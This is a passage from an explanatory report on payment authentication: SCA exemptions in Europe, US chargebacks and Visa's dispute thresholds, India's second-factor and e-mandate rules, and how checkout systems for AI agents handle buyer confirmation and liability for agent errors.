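Most of the weakening of SCA therefore came from payments made outside the rule, lawfully or not. The exemptions worked fairly well, probably because a provider that uses them has to pay for the fraud and, with TRA, can lose the right to use them. The risk of a challenge also protects exempted payments, because thieves can't be sure which payments an issuer will exempt. The low fraud rate on these payments therefore doesn't mean they would be safe if SCA didn't exist.

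The other reading is that merchants tolerated SCA because of the exemptions. This can't be tested directly, but the numbers make it plausible. Challenging every payment in the first group would have more than doubled 3-D Secure challenges in France, from 1.15 billion to about 2.6 billion. Even if this had stopped all €28 million of the group's fraud, merchants with a 10% margin would have lost more profit than they saved if the challenges drove away more than 0.56% of sales. For the payments that broke the rules, the break-even point was 5.3% of sales. Challenging those payments was therefore much easier to justify, and they were among the payments that France told issuers to refuse.

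The exemptions did not get all merchants to follow the rules. Merchants could have requested an exemption through 3-D Secure for many of the payments that made up the €12.1 billion of breaches in 2024, but some avoided 3-D Secure because it cost money or might lead to a challenge. They changed their behaviour because issuers began refusing the payments. A single bank would have had little reason to do this alone, because its customers' cards would have failed at shops where other banks' cards worked. The OSMP removed most of that disadvantage by giving all issuers the same limits and dates. In September 2026, it reported that the main French issuers were applying the plan correctly, but it was still urging independent issuers and some subsidiaries of large groups to do the same.

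## Chargebacks: when dropping a check costs the merchant

No American law requires online shops to authenticate people who pay by card, so a US merchant can leave out the checks that European issuers enforce by refusing payments that lack them. But if a purchase turns out to be fraudulent or unwanted, the cardholder can dispute it, and the merchant often loses the money through a chargeback. The merchant can therefore choose its checks, but it bears some of the losses from that choice.

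### How a dispute works

Suppose a cardholder disputes a $138 charge for shoes. The bank that issued the card has to give a reason for the dispute. Visa sorts these reasons into fraud, problems with bank approval, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrive or don't match their description, according to Solidgate, a payment company. ChargebackStop, which sells dispute services, explains that the reason determines what evidence the merchant needs. To answer a fraud claim, the merchant has to show that the cardholder took part in the purchase. If the buyer claims the shoes were not as described, the merchant has to show what it advertised and what it sent.

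The issuer usually credits the cardholder while it investigates. It reclaims the $138 from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. Before a formal chargeback on Mastercard's network, the merchant can try to settle the dispute informally by refunding the buyer or sending evidence, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026). If the merchant doesn't respond, the formal chargeback begins.

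A merchant that contests the chargeback sends its evidence through the acquirer, and the issuer decides whether to continue the dispute. If neither side gives up, the card network makes a final ruling in arbitration. Disputes over a pair of shoes rarely get that far, because the arbitration fee can exceed the price of the shoes. The acquirer also charges the merchant a fee for each dispute, often even when the merchant wins.

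The issuer has a commercial reason to favour its customer. Javelin's *Chargebacks* (2026), which Mastercard published, found that 76% of issuers saw cardholders use a card more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud. Only 27% saw cardholders use it less after losing one. These are issuers' own impressions, and Mastercard sells dispute tools. But Reshmi Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, similarly warns merchants in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no record of what the buyer authorised.

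### What a merchant gains by authenticating the buyer

The merchant bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the buyer authorised and authenticated the payment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Merchants can avoid that loss by using 3-D Secure. Under the card networks' liability shift, the issuer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if it has authenticated the buyer.

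Suppose a merchant sells 10,000 orders a month at $80, makes $8 on each, and loses 30 of them to fraud. Each fraudulent order costs it $92: $72 for goods it won't get back and an assumed $20 dispute fee. Fraud therefore costs $2,760 a month, the profit on 345 orders. The merchant gains from 3-D Secure if the extra step drives away fewer than 3.45% of its orders. With only 10 fraudulent orders a month, the break-even point falls to 1.15%, so a merchant with little fraud has much less reason to add the step.

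European merchants mostly don't have this choice, because the law sets when buyers must authenticate. An American merchant can send only its riskier orders through 3-D Secure. The issuer has a reason to be careful because it will bear the loss, but no law requires it to challenge the buyer. The merchant may therefore get the liability shift without the buyer seeing anything.

The liability shift also covers only fraud, so a buyer who approved a payment with a fingerprint can still dispute shoes that arrived in the wrong size. The shift therefore gives merchants a reason to verify who is paying, but no reason to show the buyer the basket.

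Agents make the liability shift harder to obtain. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by a US law firm, explains that an agent's order can look suspicious to an issuer because it comes from a data centre and involves no typing or screen movements. The issuer then sends a challenge by text message, which the agent can't receive, and the payment fails. The merchant may then have to choose between losing the sale and skipping 3-D Secure, which leaves it with the fraud risk.

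### Visa's limits on disputes

Card networks also penalise merchants and acquirers with too many disputes. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP) has combined several older programmes since June 2025. Each month, Visa divides the number of fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled payments, counting only payments where the card was not physically present. These are the current limits, from Visa (2025) and Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). The fees come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com:

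| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio | Fee per dispute or fraud report |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant in the US, Canada, the EU, Asia-Pacific or Latin America | 1.5% | $8 |
| Merchant in Central Europe, the Middle East or Africa | 2.2% | $8 |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% | $8, for merchants at 0.5% or more |

In most regions, the limits apply only above 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. Until April 2026, the merchant limit in the US and EU was 2.2%. In Europe and Asia-Pacific, Visa charges a different fee instead of the VAMP fee for some fraud chargebacks.

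The minimum of 1,500 exempts most small shops. A merchant with a ratio of 1.5% needs 100,000 online Visa payments a month to reach 1,500, and one with 20,000 payments would need a ratio of 7.5%. Visa's previous programme was stricter with small shops. It covered merchants once they had 100 disputes a month and a ratio of 0.9%, and could eventually bar them from accepting Visa, according to Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022).

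Smaller merchants now face this pressure through their acquirers. An acquirer with 10 million payments a month reaches the 0.5% limit at 50,000 fraud reports and disputes, which would cost it $200,000 in fees that month. It can pass these fees on to the merchants that contributed to the problem, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. Acquirers can also set their own limits, and Chargeflow, which sells dispute services, reports that many are stricter than Visa.

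Redo points out that a dispute stays in the ratio even if the merchant wins it. But Visa excludes complaints that merchants settle through dedicated services before a formal dispute, and some fraud reports that merchants answer with strong evidence. A merchant near the limit therefore has a reason to refund a complaining customer quickly, even one it thinks is lying. It also gains more from a confirmation that prevents a dispute than from a record that helps it win one.

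When the liability shift passes the loss to the issuer, the merchant can still move closer to the limit. Fraud reports count even if no chargeback follows, and Visa's list of exclusions doesn't mention authenticated payments.

### How a few more disputes can cost thousands of dollars

Because of Visa's limit, some unwanted orders do more harm than others. The earlier calculation of when dropping a confirmation is profitable assumed that they all did the same amount.

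Suppose a merchant takes 100,000 Visa payments a month at $80 each and earns a margin of $8 on each one. It gets 1,400 fraud reports and disputes a month, or 1.4% of payments. It drops a confirmation and recovers 2,000 orders, which earns it $16,000. But some buyers dispute purchases they didn't want, and each dispute costs the merchant $92.

| Extra disputes | Ratio | Cost of extra disputes | Visa fees | Net gain from dropping the confirmation |
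|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.42% | $4,600 | $0 | $11,400 |
| 100 | 1.47% | $9,200 | $0 | $6,800 |
| 131 | 1.499% | $12,052 | $0 | $3,948 |
| 132 | 1.500% | $12,144 | $12,256 | −$8,400 |

The 132nd dispute costs more than $12,000 because Visa then charges $8 for every fraud report and dispute that month, including the 1,400 the merchant already had. The table assumes that the acquirer passes the whole fee on to the merchant.

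Losing its payment processor may worry the merchant more than the fee. Goodwin, a US law firm, notes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that processors and acquirers can drop merchants with high chargeback rates. This merchant takes $800,000 a month in Visa payments, so even a 2% chance of losing a month of those sales costs it $16,000 on average, as much as it gained by dropping the confirmation.

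This pressure applies only to merchants that are close to a limit. If the merchant had started at 0.5%, it could have added more than 1,000 disputes before Visa charged it anything. But the direct cost of the disputes would have made dropping the confirmation unprofitable at 174 extra disputes. For most merchants, the cost of each dispute probably matters more than Visa's limit.

The disputes can also arrive months after the sale. On Mastercard's network, a cardholder has 120 days from the payment to claim they didn't authorise it, according to Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*. A shop that simplifies its checkout for the Christmas season may still receive disputes in April.

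### Cardholders who dispute their own purchases

In first-party misuse, also called friendly fraud, cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves. An authentication record helps a merchant answer these claims but does little to stop people from making them.

Reliable figures are scarce. SeamlessChex, a payment company, says Visa estimates that roughly 75% of all disputes are friendly fraud, but the same page gives the wrong limits for Visa's monitoring programme, so the figure deserves little weight. Better but narrower data from Elavon, an acquirer, show that 41% of its Mastercard chargebacks in 2024 were claims that the cardholder had not authorised the payment. That figure covers purchases in shops as well as online, and doesn't show how many of the claims were true.

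Even a perfect count would include both dishonest and confused people. Visa's *Other Fraud*, a guide for merchants, lists an unclear merchant name as a common cause of fraud claims. Google's product manager blamed family and acquaintances for most of the chargebacks in its app store. Agents are likely to add to the confusion. If an agent picks a shop the buyer has never heard of, the buyer may see the name on a statement and report a stolen card in good faith.

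Published win rates are also hard to interpret, because merchants contest the disputes they expect to win, and the companies that report the rates often sell services for contesting disputes.

In 2023, Visa made it easier for merchants to contest false fraud claims. A merchant can point to earlier purchases that the cardholder didn't dispute and that share details with the new one, such as the same device. Visa estimated that this could save small businesses more than $1 billion over five years, according to FF News' *Visa Program Combats Friendly Fraud Losses For Small Businesses Globally*. An agent's order may come from the provider's computers rather than the buyer's phone, so the merchant may not have a matching device to point to. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4* reports that Visa was due to change these rules on 24 October 2026, which may affect how well the rules work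 for agent purchases.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The existing categories handle theft well but have trouble with mistakes:

| What happened | Does a dispute category fit? | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card through an agent | Yes, fraud | The issuer if the payment was properly authenticated, otherwise the merchant |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Not clearly | The cardholder under Visa's rules, but the merchant if it can't defend itself |
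| The agent obeyed, but the buyer regrets the purchase | No | The cardholder, unless the merchant gives in or loses the dispute |

Suresh considers liability for fraud reasonably settled. If the agent authenticates properly and the network issues a token correctly, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk, as with other authenticated payments that use tokens. The networks have not yet created a liability shift for agents' mistakes.

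Now suppose the buyer asked for road-running shoes and the agent bought trail shoes for $138. The buyer might claim they didn't authorise the purchase. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026. The rules hold the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* by the web-agent company TinyFish. An issuer that follows the rules should reject the fraud claim, and Visa's promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised charges wouldn't help the buyer.

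Mastercard's position is less clear. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public rules on processing payments didn't mention agents. Its May 2026 chargeback guide had no category for them either, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*.

The buyer could instead claim that the shoes were not as described. But the merchant advertised trail shoes, received an order for them and sent them, so it should win if it kept good records. Its position is weaker if the agent passed on the buyer's limits and the merchant's software did not apply them.

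A chargeback can't recover the loss from the agent's provider, even though the provider made the mistake. Chargebacks move money between the issuer and the acquirer, and the provider is usually neither. The buyer or merchant would need a separate claim against the provider, probably under a contract. Goodwin expects large merchants to make agent platforms accept this risk, while small merchants will often lack the bargaining power.

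Disputes over purchases the buyer regrets are harder still. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket is useless, although the airline sold exactly what the agent requested. Goodwin argues that the traveller could claim a usable ticket was an implied condition, and that buyers who merely dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to describe it as a delivery problem. Suresh thinks merchants can often win such disputes, but each one takes work. If the shoe merchant makes 10% on a $138 pair, an hour of staff time can cost more than the $13.80 it earned, and the dispute stays in Visa's ratio even if the merchant wins.

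A buyer's dispute rights also depend on the type of card. US credit-card law gives buyers broader rights to dispute goods they didn't accept, while debit-card law mainly covers unauthorised transfers and errors. Speakers discussed this difference in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

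Making an agent provider bear all the harm from orders outside the buyer's instructions would change its incentives considerably. In the earlier example, a provider earning 4% of each sale would keep a confirmation if it bore more than 20% of the harm from unwanted orders. This change could push its share above 20%, but not for purchases that followed the instructions and still disappointed the buyer.

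In April 2026, American Express announced that it would in future protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and sends American Express an authenticated record of what the customer intended to buy. This resembles the 3-D Secure bargain, because American Express takes on a loss in return for better evidence, but the buyer doesn't have to approve the finished basket. Suresh notes that the promise doesn't settle what the merchant will have to pay.

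Nobody has published useful data on how often people dispute agents' purchases. When American Express announced its protection, its executive Luke Gebb told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agentic commerce as transactions. In mid-2026, TinyFish's *Why payments are building agent standing first* found no public dispute figures for Visa's work with ChatGPT, and noted that people would still approve most early purchases. Early dispute numbers will therefore have the same weakness as Stripe's low fraud figures.

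### How many disputes a confirmation must prevent

A buyer who saw the trail shoes and pressed "yes" can't easily claim that the agent exceeded its instructions. A confirmation therefore protects the merchant as well as the buyer, and the merchant can estimate when that protection is worth the sales it loses.

In the earlier example, a confirmation that lost 5% of 1,000 orders cost the merchant $400. If each dispute costs $92, the confirmation has to prevent five disputes to pay for itself. If it loses only 1% of orders, it costs $80, and preventing one dispute is enough.

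Many unhappy buyers don't open a dispute, so the agent's error rate would have to be higher than these numbers imply to justify a confirmation. If one in five opens one, the agent would have to get about 22 orders in 1,000 wrong before the confirmation was worth the 5% loss. This estimate leaves out returns, which would make the confirmation more valuable. A merchant still has a much stronger reason to keep a quick confirmation than a slow one, and may have no reason to keep either if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

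Merchants and agent providers can also ask for confirmation on only some purchases. Goodwin recommends pausing when the shop is unusual, the amount is out of character or the payment method is new. According to Goodwin, reviewing the terms before every purchase would be safer but would make the product less attractive. Selective checks lose fewer sales than checking every purchase, but they wouldn't catch an ordinary-looking order for trail shoes from a familiar shop.

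Fear of disputes can also lead merchants to block purchases that buyers want. A person whose card fails can try another card. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that an agent may instead give up or buy from a different shop without telling anyone. The merchant may never learn that its fraud checks lost it a sale.

### What chargebacks miss

A chargeback happens only if someone notices a problem and decides it is worth a complaint. Suppose an agent pays $6 too much for groceries every week because it compares prices poorly. The buyer loses $312 over a year, but no single order looks wrong, and each contains what the buyer asked for. If the same agent shops for 100,000 households, together they lose $600,000 a week, and the merchants may not receive any disputes.

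Buyers can also have reasons not to dispute a charge. Some risk losing an account they depend on, as parents of *Fortnite* players did when Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges. Others may blame themselves for giving the agent a vague instruction. In all these cases, neither the cost of disputes nor Visa's ratio gives the merchant a reason to restore a confirmation.

An agent can also pay by methods that don't allow chargebacks. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay immediately in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It has no procedure for reversing disputed payments. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose such systems. The banks have an interest in this argument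 because they earn fees on card payments. But a merchant that accepts stablecoins through x402 avoids both card fees and chargebacks, so it would bear less of the cost of dropping a confirmation.

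## India's second-factor rule for card and recurring payments

Since 1 August 2009, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, has required a second check on the buyer for most online card payments. Indian merchants cannot skip authentication on these payments and accept the chargebacks, as American merchants can. RBI announced the rule that February in *Credit/Debit Card transactions* (2009), which gave banks five and a half months to prepare.

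RBI calls the second check an additional factor of authentication. At first, this check only had to use "information not visible on the cards", so a fixed password was enough. Most of the industry later settled on a one-time code that the bank texts to the customer's phone. By 2011 RBI had extended the rule to telephone orders and regular payments under standing instructions.

### How it differs from the European rule

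RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025* (2025) is the current version of the rule, and banks and payment companies had to comply with it by April 2026. Every domestic digital payment needs two factors unless RBI has exempted it. For online payments, at least one factor must produce a proof unique to that transaction, but unlike European dynamic linking, the rule doesn't specify that the proof must match the amount and payee. If a customer loses money on a payment that broke these rules, the issuer must compensate them in full.

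The larger difference is in the exemptions. (₹100 was worth a little over a dollar in September 2026.)

| Payment | India | European Economic Area |
|---|---|---|
| Small online card payment | Two factors | Provider may skip SCA up to €30, with a running limit |
| Low-risk online card payment | Two factors, and the issuer may add checks | Provider with little fraud may skip SCA |
| Online card payment to a trusted shop | Two factors | Issuer may skip SCA |
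| Later payments in a series | No new check up to ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for three kinds of payment | No new check if the amount stays the same |
| Domestic sale through a foreign acquirer | Forbidden for card payments | Outside the rule |

India's remaining exemptions are narrow. They cover small contactless and offline payments, road tolls, some prepaid cards, and travel bookings on company cards.

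An Indian issuer can score the risk of a payment, but only to decide whether to ask for more than two factors. A regular customer buying a ₹200 book therefore faces the same minimum check as a stranger buying a television. The French figures on exempted payments suggest that this uniform minimum is wasteful, although Indian merchants have fewer categories under which to mislabel a payment.

In December 2016, weeks after the government had withdrawn most banknotes from circulation, RBI let customers opt out of the second factor for online card payments up to ₹2,000, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The 2025 directions repealed this option.

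### Uber's foreign acquirer

Uber's app charges a stored card when the ride ends, so the passenger can just get out of the car. In India, the second factor would have required the passenger to stop and enter a code. Uber avoided this by sending the payment abroad, because the rule did not require a second factor for payments to foreign merchants. On a ₹500 ride in Delhi, an international payment gateway charged the passenger's Indian card. Uber then sent 80% of the fare, ₹400, to the driver's Indian account by wire transfer from Wells Fargo, an American bank, according to a press report republished by Nishith Desai Associates.

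Local taxi companies used Indian gateways, so they had to ask for the code. According to CAsansaar, they complained to RBI that Uber had an unfair advantage. In August 2014, the Association of Radio Taxis wrote to RBI with questions about the rule (Nishith Desai Associates, 2014).

RBI responded on 22 August with *Security Issues and Risk mitigation measures related to Card Not Present (CNP)* (2014). Without naming Uber, it condemned the "camouflaging and flouting" of its instructions. It had told banks in October 2010 that a link to an overseas website or gateway was no reason to relax the rule, but some companies had used such links anyway. RBI now also required an Indian bank to acquire the payment and settle it in rupees when someone used an Indian card to buy goods or services provided in India. Companies with existing arrangements had until 31 October to comply.

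The order did not apply to genuine foreign purchases. Capitalmind (2014) explained that an Indian could still buy books from Amazon's American site without a second factor, but would need one at Amazon India. FinTech Futures' *Domestic Routing Mandate Could Hinder CNP Transactions in India* (2014) warned that the order could affect Google Play and Amazon as well as Uber.

In November 2014, Uber began charging Indian passengers through Paytm, a mobile wallet. Passengers used the second factor when adding money to the wallet, and Uber could then deduct each fare without another code. This gave Uber most of what it had wanted, with two protections that the foreign gateway lacked. The account holder had authenticated at least once, and losses from theft or a billing error were limited to the wallet's balance. In May 2015, Uber also began testing cash payments in Hyderabad.

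### Regular payments and the 24-hour notice

Subscriptions were harder to fit into the rule, because the customer isn't there to enter a code when each payment falls due. RBI had formally required the second factor for standing instructions since 2011. In August 2019, after requests from the industry, it relaxed this in *Processing of e-mandate on cards for recurring transactions* (2019). An "e-mandate" is an electronic mandate for a series of payments. For a music subscription at ₹499 a month, it works like this:

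1. The customer registers the mandate with the issuer and passes the second factor. The mandate has an end date and, if the amount can vary, a maximum that the customer chooses.
2. The customer also passes the second factor for the first payment, which the issuer can combine with registration.
3. At least 24 hours before each later payment, the issuer sends the customer a message with the merchant's name, the amount, the date and the reason.
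4. The customer can stop that payment or the whole mandate. Otherwise the money leaves the account.
5. If a payment exceeds RBI's limit, the customer must pass the second factor again.

As with Amazon's undo button, a customer who does nothing still pays, so the notice probably catches fewer unwanted payments than asking the customer to confirm would. Having the issuer send the notice also matters, because a merchant might be tempted to make it easy to miss, while the issuer loses very little if the customer cancels.

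Stopping a payment requires the second factor too. This prevents a stranger from cancelling somebody's insurance, but it also adds a step for customers who want to cancel.

### Missed deadlines and failed payments

The Indian Banks' Association asked for more time, and RBI gave the industry until 31 March 2021. Most banks were still not ready as that date approached, according to Business Insider India's *Indian banks get a six-month breather to comply with RBI's new framework*. The outlet reported a fine of ₹500,000 for each failed transaction. Companies including Axis Bank and American Express had begun telling customers that they would stop handling recurring payments.

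RBI then granted another six months to prevent "possible large-scale customer inconvenience and default" (*Reserve Bank of India extends timeline for processing of recurring online transactions*, 2021). It noted "with serious concern" the industry's failure to comply and threatened "stringent supervisory action" over any further delay. It did not extend the deadline again.

On 1 October 2021, banks began refusing payments that did not comply. Money9's *Widespread disruption in payments feared as new RBI norms kick in today* (2021) reported industry fears that 50–60% of recurring transactions might fail. Neither RBI nor the banks appear to have published a count of the actual failures, but Outlook Business described customers who couldn't pay for a music app or update their details in Apple's App Store. A customer quoted in Inc42's *How Equipped Is The Fintech Industry To Implement RBI’s Norms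 On Recurring* had received seven calls between 12.20 and 4.29 a.m. asking for approval of a legitimate $12.99 payment.

Many of these failures happened because banks and merchants were unprepared, not because customers refused to pay. By June 2022 customers had registered 62.5 million mandates, and more than 3,400 foreign merchants were taking part, according to Inc42's *RBI Increases E-Mandate Limit For Recurring Payments To INR 15,000*. The system was therefore workable at scale within nine months, although these figures don't show how many subscriptions ended in that time.

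### How the limit rose

The industry had more success with the limit than with the deadline.

| RBI's decision | Largest later payment without a new second factor |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | ₹2,000 |
| December 2020 | ₹5,000 |
| June 2022 | ₹15,000 |
| December 2023 | ₹100,000 for mutual funds, insurance premiums and credit-card bills |

In *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions*, RBI said it raised the limit to ₹5,000 partly because unnamed "stakeholders" had requested an increase. Before the next increase, stakeholders had asked for a limit that would cover larger subscriptions, insurance premiums and education fees. The general limit rose 7.5-fold in under three years, far faster than prices. In 2021, a company charging ₹6,000 for an annual subscription needed its customers to authenticate every renewal, but by late 2022 it could charge anyone who ignored the notice.

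RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), which replaced the earlier circulars on e-mandates in April 2026, kept the same limits. It sets no total across a series of payments, so a merchant could collect ₹15,000 a month, or ₹180,000 a year, after one check. It also drops the advance notice for automatic top-ups of toll and transit cards. It exempts e-mandates from any other limits the customer has set, so someone who caps online card payments at ₹5,000 could still be charged ₹15,000 under a mandate that allows that amount.

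Draft rules from November 2026 would leave a similar gap. They would require banks to offer a "stop switch" that blocks new payments and new mandates but lets existing recurring mandates continue (Business Standard, *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud*, 2026). A customer who used the switch because an AI agent was overspending would have to cancel any e-mandate behind those purchases separately.

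### AI agents on UPI

Neither the card rule nor the e-mandate suits an agent told to buy shoes overnight. The purchase happens only once, and the agent can't wait 24 hours after a notice if the price may rise again. Indian companies have therefore turned to features of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system for instant payments between bank accounts. A person normally approves a UPI payment with a PIN on their phone. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) reports that UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion in August 2026. The average payment was therefore about ₹1,200.

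In October 2025, the payment company Razorpay, OpenAI and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, announced a pilot for buying through ChatGPT. The grocer BigBasket was among the first shops. The pilot relied on two features:

- UPI Circle lets an account holder give somebody else permission to pay from the account, and that can now be an AI agent.
- Reserve Pay lets the customer set money aside for a particular merchant, which can then take several payments from it.

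Banks currently limit each reserved sum to about ₹10,000 ($105), held for up to 90 days, according to Apetrei (2026) in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*. That would cover about eight average UPI payments. The customer authenticates when reserving the money, much as Uber's passengers did when they topped up Paytm. If the agent makes a bad purchase, it can waste at most the reserved sum, and only at the chosen shop.

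Razorpay promoted the service as "no typing a UPI PIN, no entering an OTP" (one-time password), as quoted in PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*. But in an example from Business Today (2025), a customer asks for the ingredients of a Thai curry, sees a choice of products and confirms before the agent pays. The pilot thus removed authentication from each purchase but kept the confirmation.

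On 1 September 2026, Reuters reported that India was preparing a system that would let agents make small payments without approval for each one (Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026)). NPCI planned to launch the system, called the Unified Agentic Protocol, in Mumbai on 10 September. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that NPCI told the industry on the evening of 9 September that the launch was on hold because RBI had not cleared it. The unresolved questions included who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. People familiar with the plan expected NPCI to spend a few months on these questions before seeking clearance again.

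RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J., raised the same problem in a speech published on 7 December. A customer who asks an assistant to analyse monthly spending has not obviously allowed it to buy anything, but if the agent uses the customer's real credentials, the bank may be unable to tell whether the customer authorised a purchase. Swaminathan said banks must enforce the limits of an agent's authority and let customers revoke it (Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026)). Apetrei reports that Pine Labs, a payment company, has not waited for the national system and already offers agent payments on UPI after a single authorisation at the start.

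### Why the rule held

India has kept its second-factor rule for one-off card payments for 17 years. The simplest explanation is that one regulator, the RBI, oversees all the banks and payment companies involved. The RBI could order every issuer to start refusing non-compliant payments on the same day, while France's observatory still had to urge some smaller issuers to follow its plan.

A uniform duty also removes much of the competitive pressure to drop a check, as SCA did in Europe. A merchant that avoids the duty can still take its rivals' customers, but they have a strong reason to report it. American shops copied Amazon's one-click button, but Indian taxi companies could not lawfully copy Uber's shortcut, so they complained to the regulator.

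RBI could then close the shortcut because the sale, the card and the customer were all in India. It could also use exchange-control law, since Uber's arrangement sent foreign currency abroad to pay for local taxi rides. European regulators lack comparable power over sellers that use acquirers outside the EEA. Even RBI has limited power over genuine foreign purchases. Since October 2026, Indian issuers have had to authenticate one-off card payments to overseas merchants, but only when the merchant or its acquirer requests it.

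Text messages also helped. They work on basic phones without a banking app, so the check was cheap to introduce. But a scammer can persuade a customer to read out the code, and RBI is now looking for protection against fraud that two factors don't stop. In April 2026 it suggested delaying certain large transfers by an hour. The November draft omitted the delay and kept controls that customers choose, such as spending limits and a trusted person who helps authenticate large transfers.

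RBI has said that the second factor made Indian payments "safe and secure", but its circulars don't give fraud rates with and without it. There is therefore much better evidence that the rule could survive than that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. UPI's growth suggests that people will authenticate billions of payments a month if the step is quick, but we can't tell from it how many more payments they would have made without a PIN.

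Subscription businesses bore much of the cost. Forrester's *Reserve Bank Of India's Auto-Debit Rule, A Mandated Trouble For Banks* argued that the 2021 change broke an arrangement that gave customers convenience and companies steady revenue. Suppose a small publisher has 1,000 subscribers paying ₹300 a month. If half the payments fail, as the industry feared, and one in five of the affected subscribers never returns, the publisher loses 100 customers and ₹30,000 a month. Some of those 100 had probably forgotten they were paying, and they benefit from no longer being charged.

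Large companies could adapt more easily. Visa and Mastercard built compliant systems with the Indian processors BillDesk and Razorpay, and a merchant already using either processor could wait for an upgrade. A small seller whose processor was late had to ask its customers to pay manually every month.

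## Agent checkouts since 2025: where the confirmations are

In September 2025, AI agents could search for flights or compare suppliers, but they typically bought nothing without a user's "express, manual approval", according to VentureBeat's *Google's new Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) allows AI agents to complete*. That month OpenAI and Google each introduced a way for agents to complete purchases. The card networks, Amazon and Meta now have their own systems, which ask for approval at different points:

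| System | Does the buyer approve each purchase? | Who asks, and what the buyer sees | Limits set in advance | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Instant Checkout (until March 2026) | Yes | ChatGPT shows the order and payment details | None | The merchant's order |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Yes, with a fingerprint or face scan | ChatGPT shows the items, total and card | Planned | What the buyer allowed the agent to buy |
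| AP2, buyer present | Yes | A secure screen shows the finished basket | Not needed | Signed mandates and receipts |
| AP2, buyer absent | No, only the limits | A secure screen shows the limits | Shops, products, price, budget, dates, card | Signed limits, mandates and receipts |
| Visa in ChatGPT | Yes, during the test phase | The agent's provider | Spending limits, approved merchants | Signed requests from the agent |
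| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes, in current practice | The agent's provider, just before checkout | Planned | Signed proof of the buyer's approval |
| American Express | Depends on the agent | The agent's provider | Depends on the agent | What the cardholder intended to buy |
| Amazon's automatic buying | No, only a target price | Amazon, when the shopper sets the price | Target price | Amazon's order history |

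AP2 is a set of technical rules for other companies to build on, so its two rows in the table describe what the rules allow. The table leaves out Meta's Muse because it is unclear whether Muse users approve each order.

### Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the US with Etsy and Shopify, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. A shopper could press a buy button, check the order and pay without leaving the ChatGPT conversation. The feature used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard from OpenAI and Stripe. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) says the merchant remained the seller.

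On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that only about a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout, as first released, had been less flexible than the company wanted. It said merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

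Other accounts suggest the programme also sold very little. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) cites several people involved who said it didn't drive sales, and a report that ChatGPT users were researching products without buying them there. *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) adds that the process was error-prone and that merchants disliked the fee.

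Walmart's conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT was one-third of its rate for purchases that sent the shopper to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Suppose a merchant earns $8 on each $80 order. If three in every 100 shoppers sent to its website buy something, it makes $24. If only one in 100 buys inside ChatGPT, it makes $4.80 after OpenAI's 4% fee.

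The one-click results would suggest the opposite, since Instant Checkout removed the trip to another site. People who click through to a shop may already be more determined to buy, which could explain part of the gap. But regular Walmart customers also have an account, a saved address and perhaps a half-filled basket on Walmart's site, so the familiar checkout may be easier for them.

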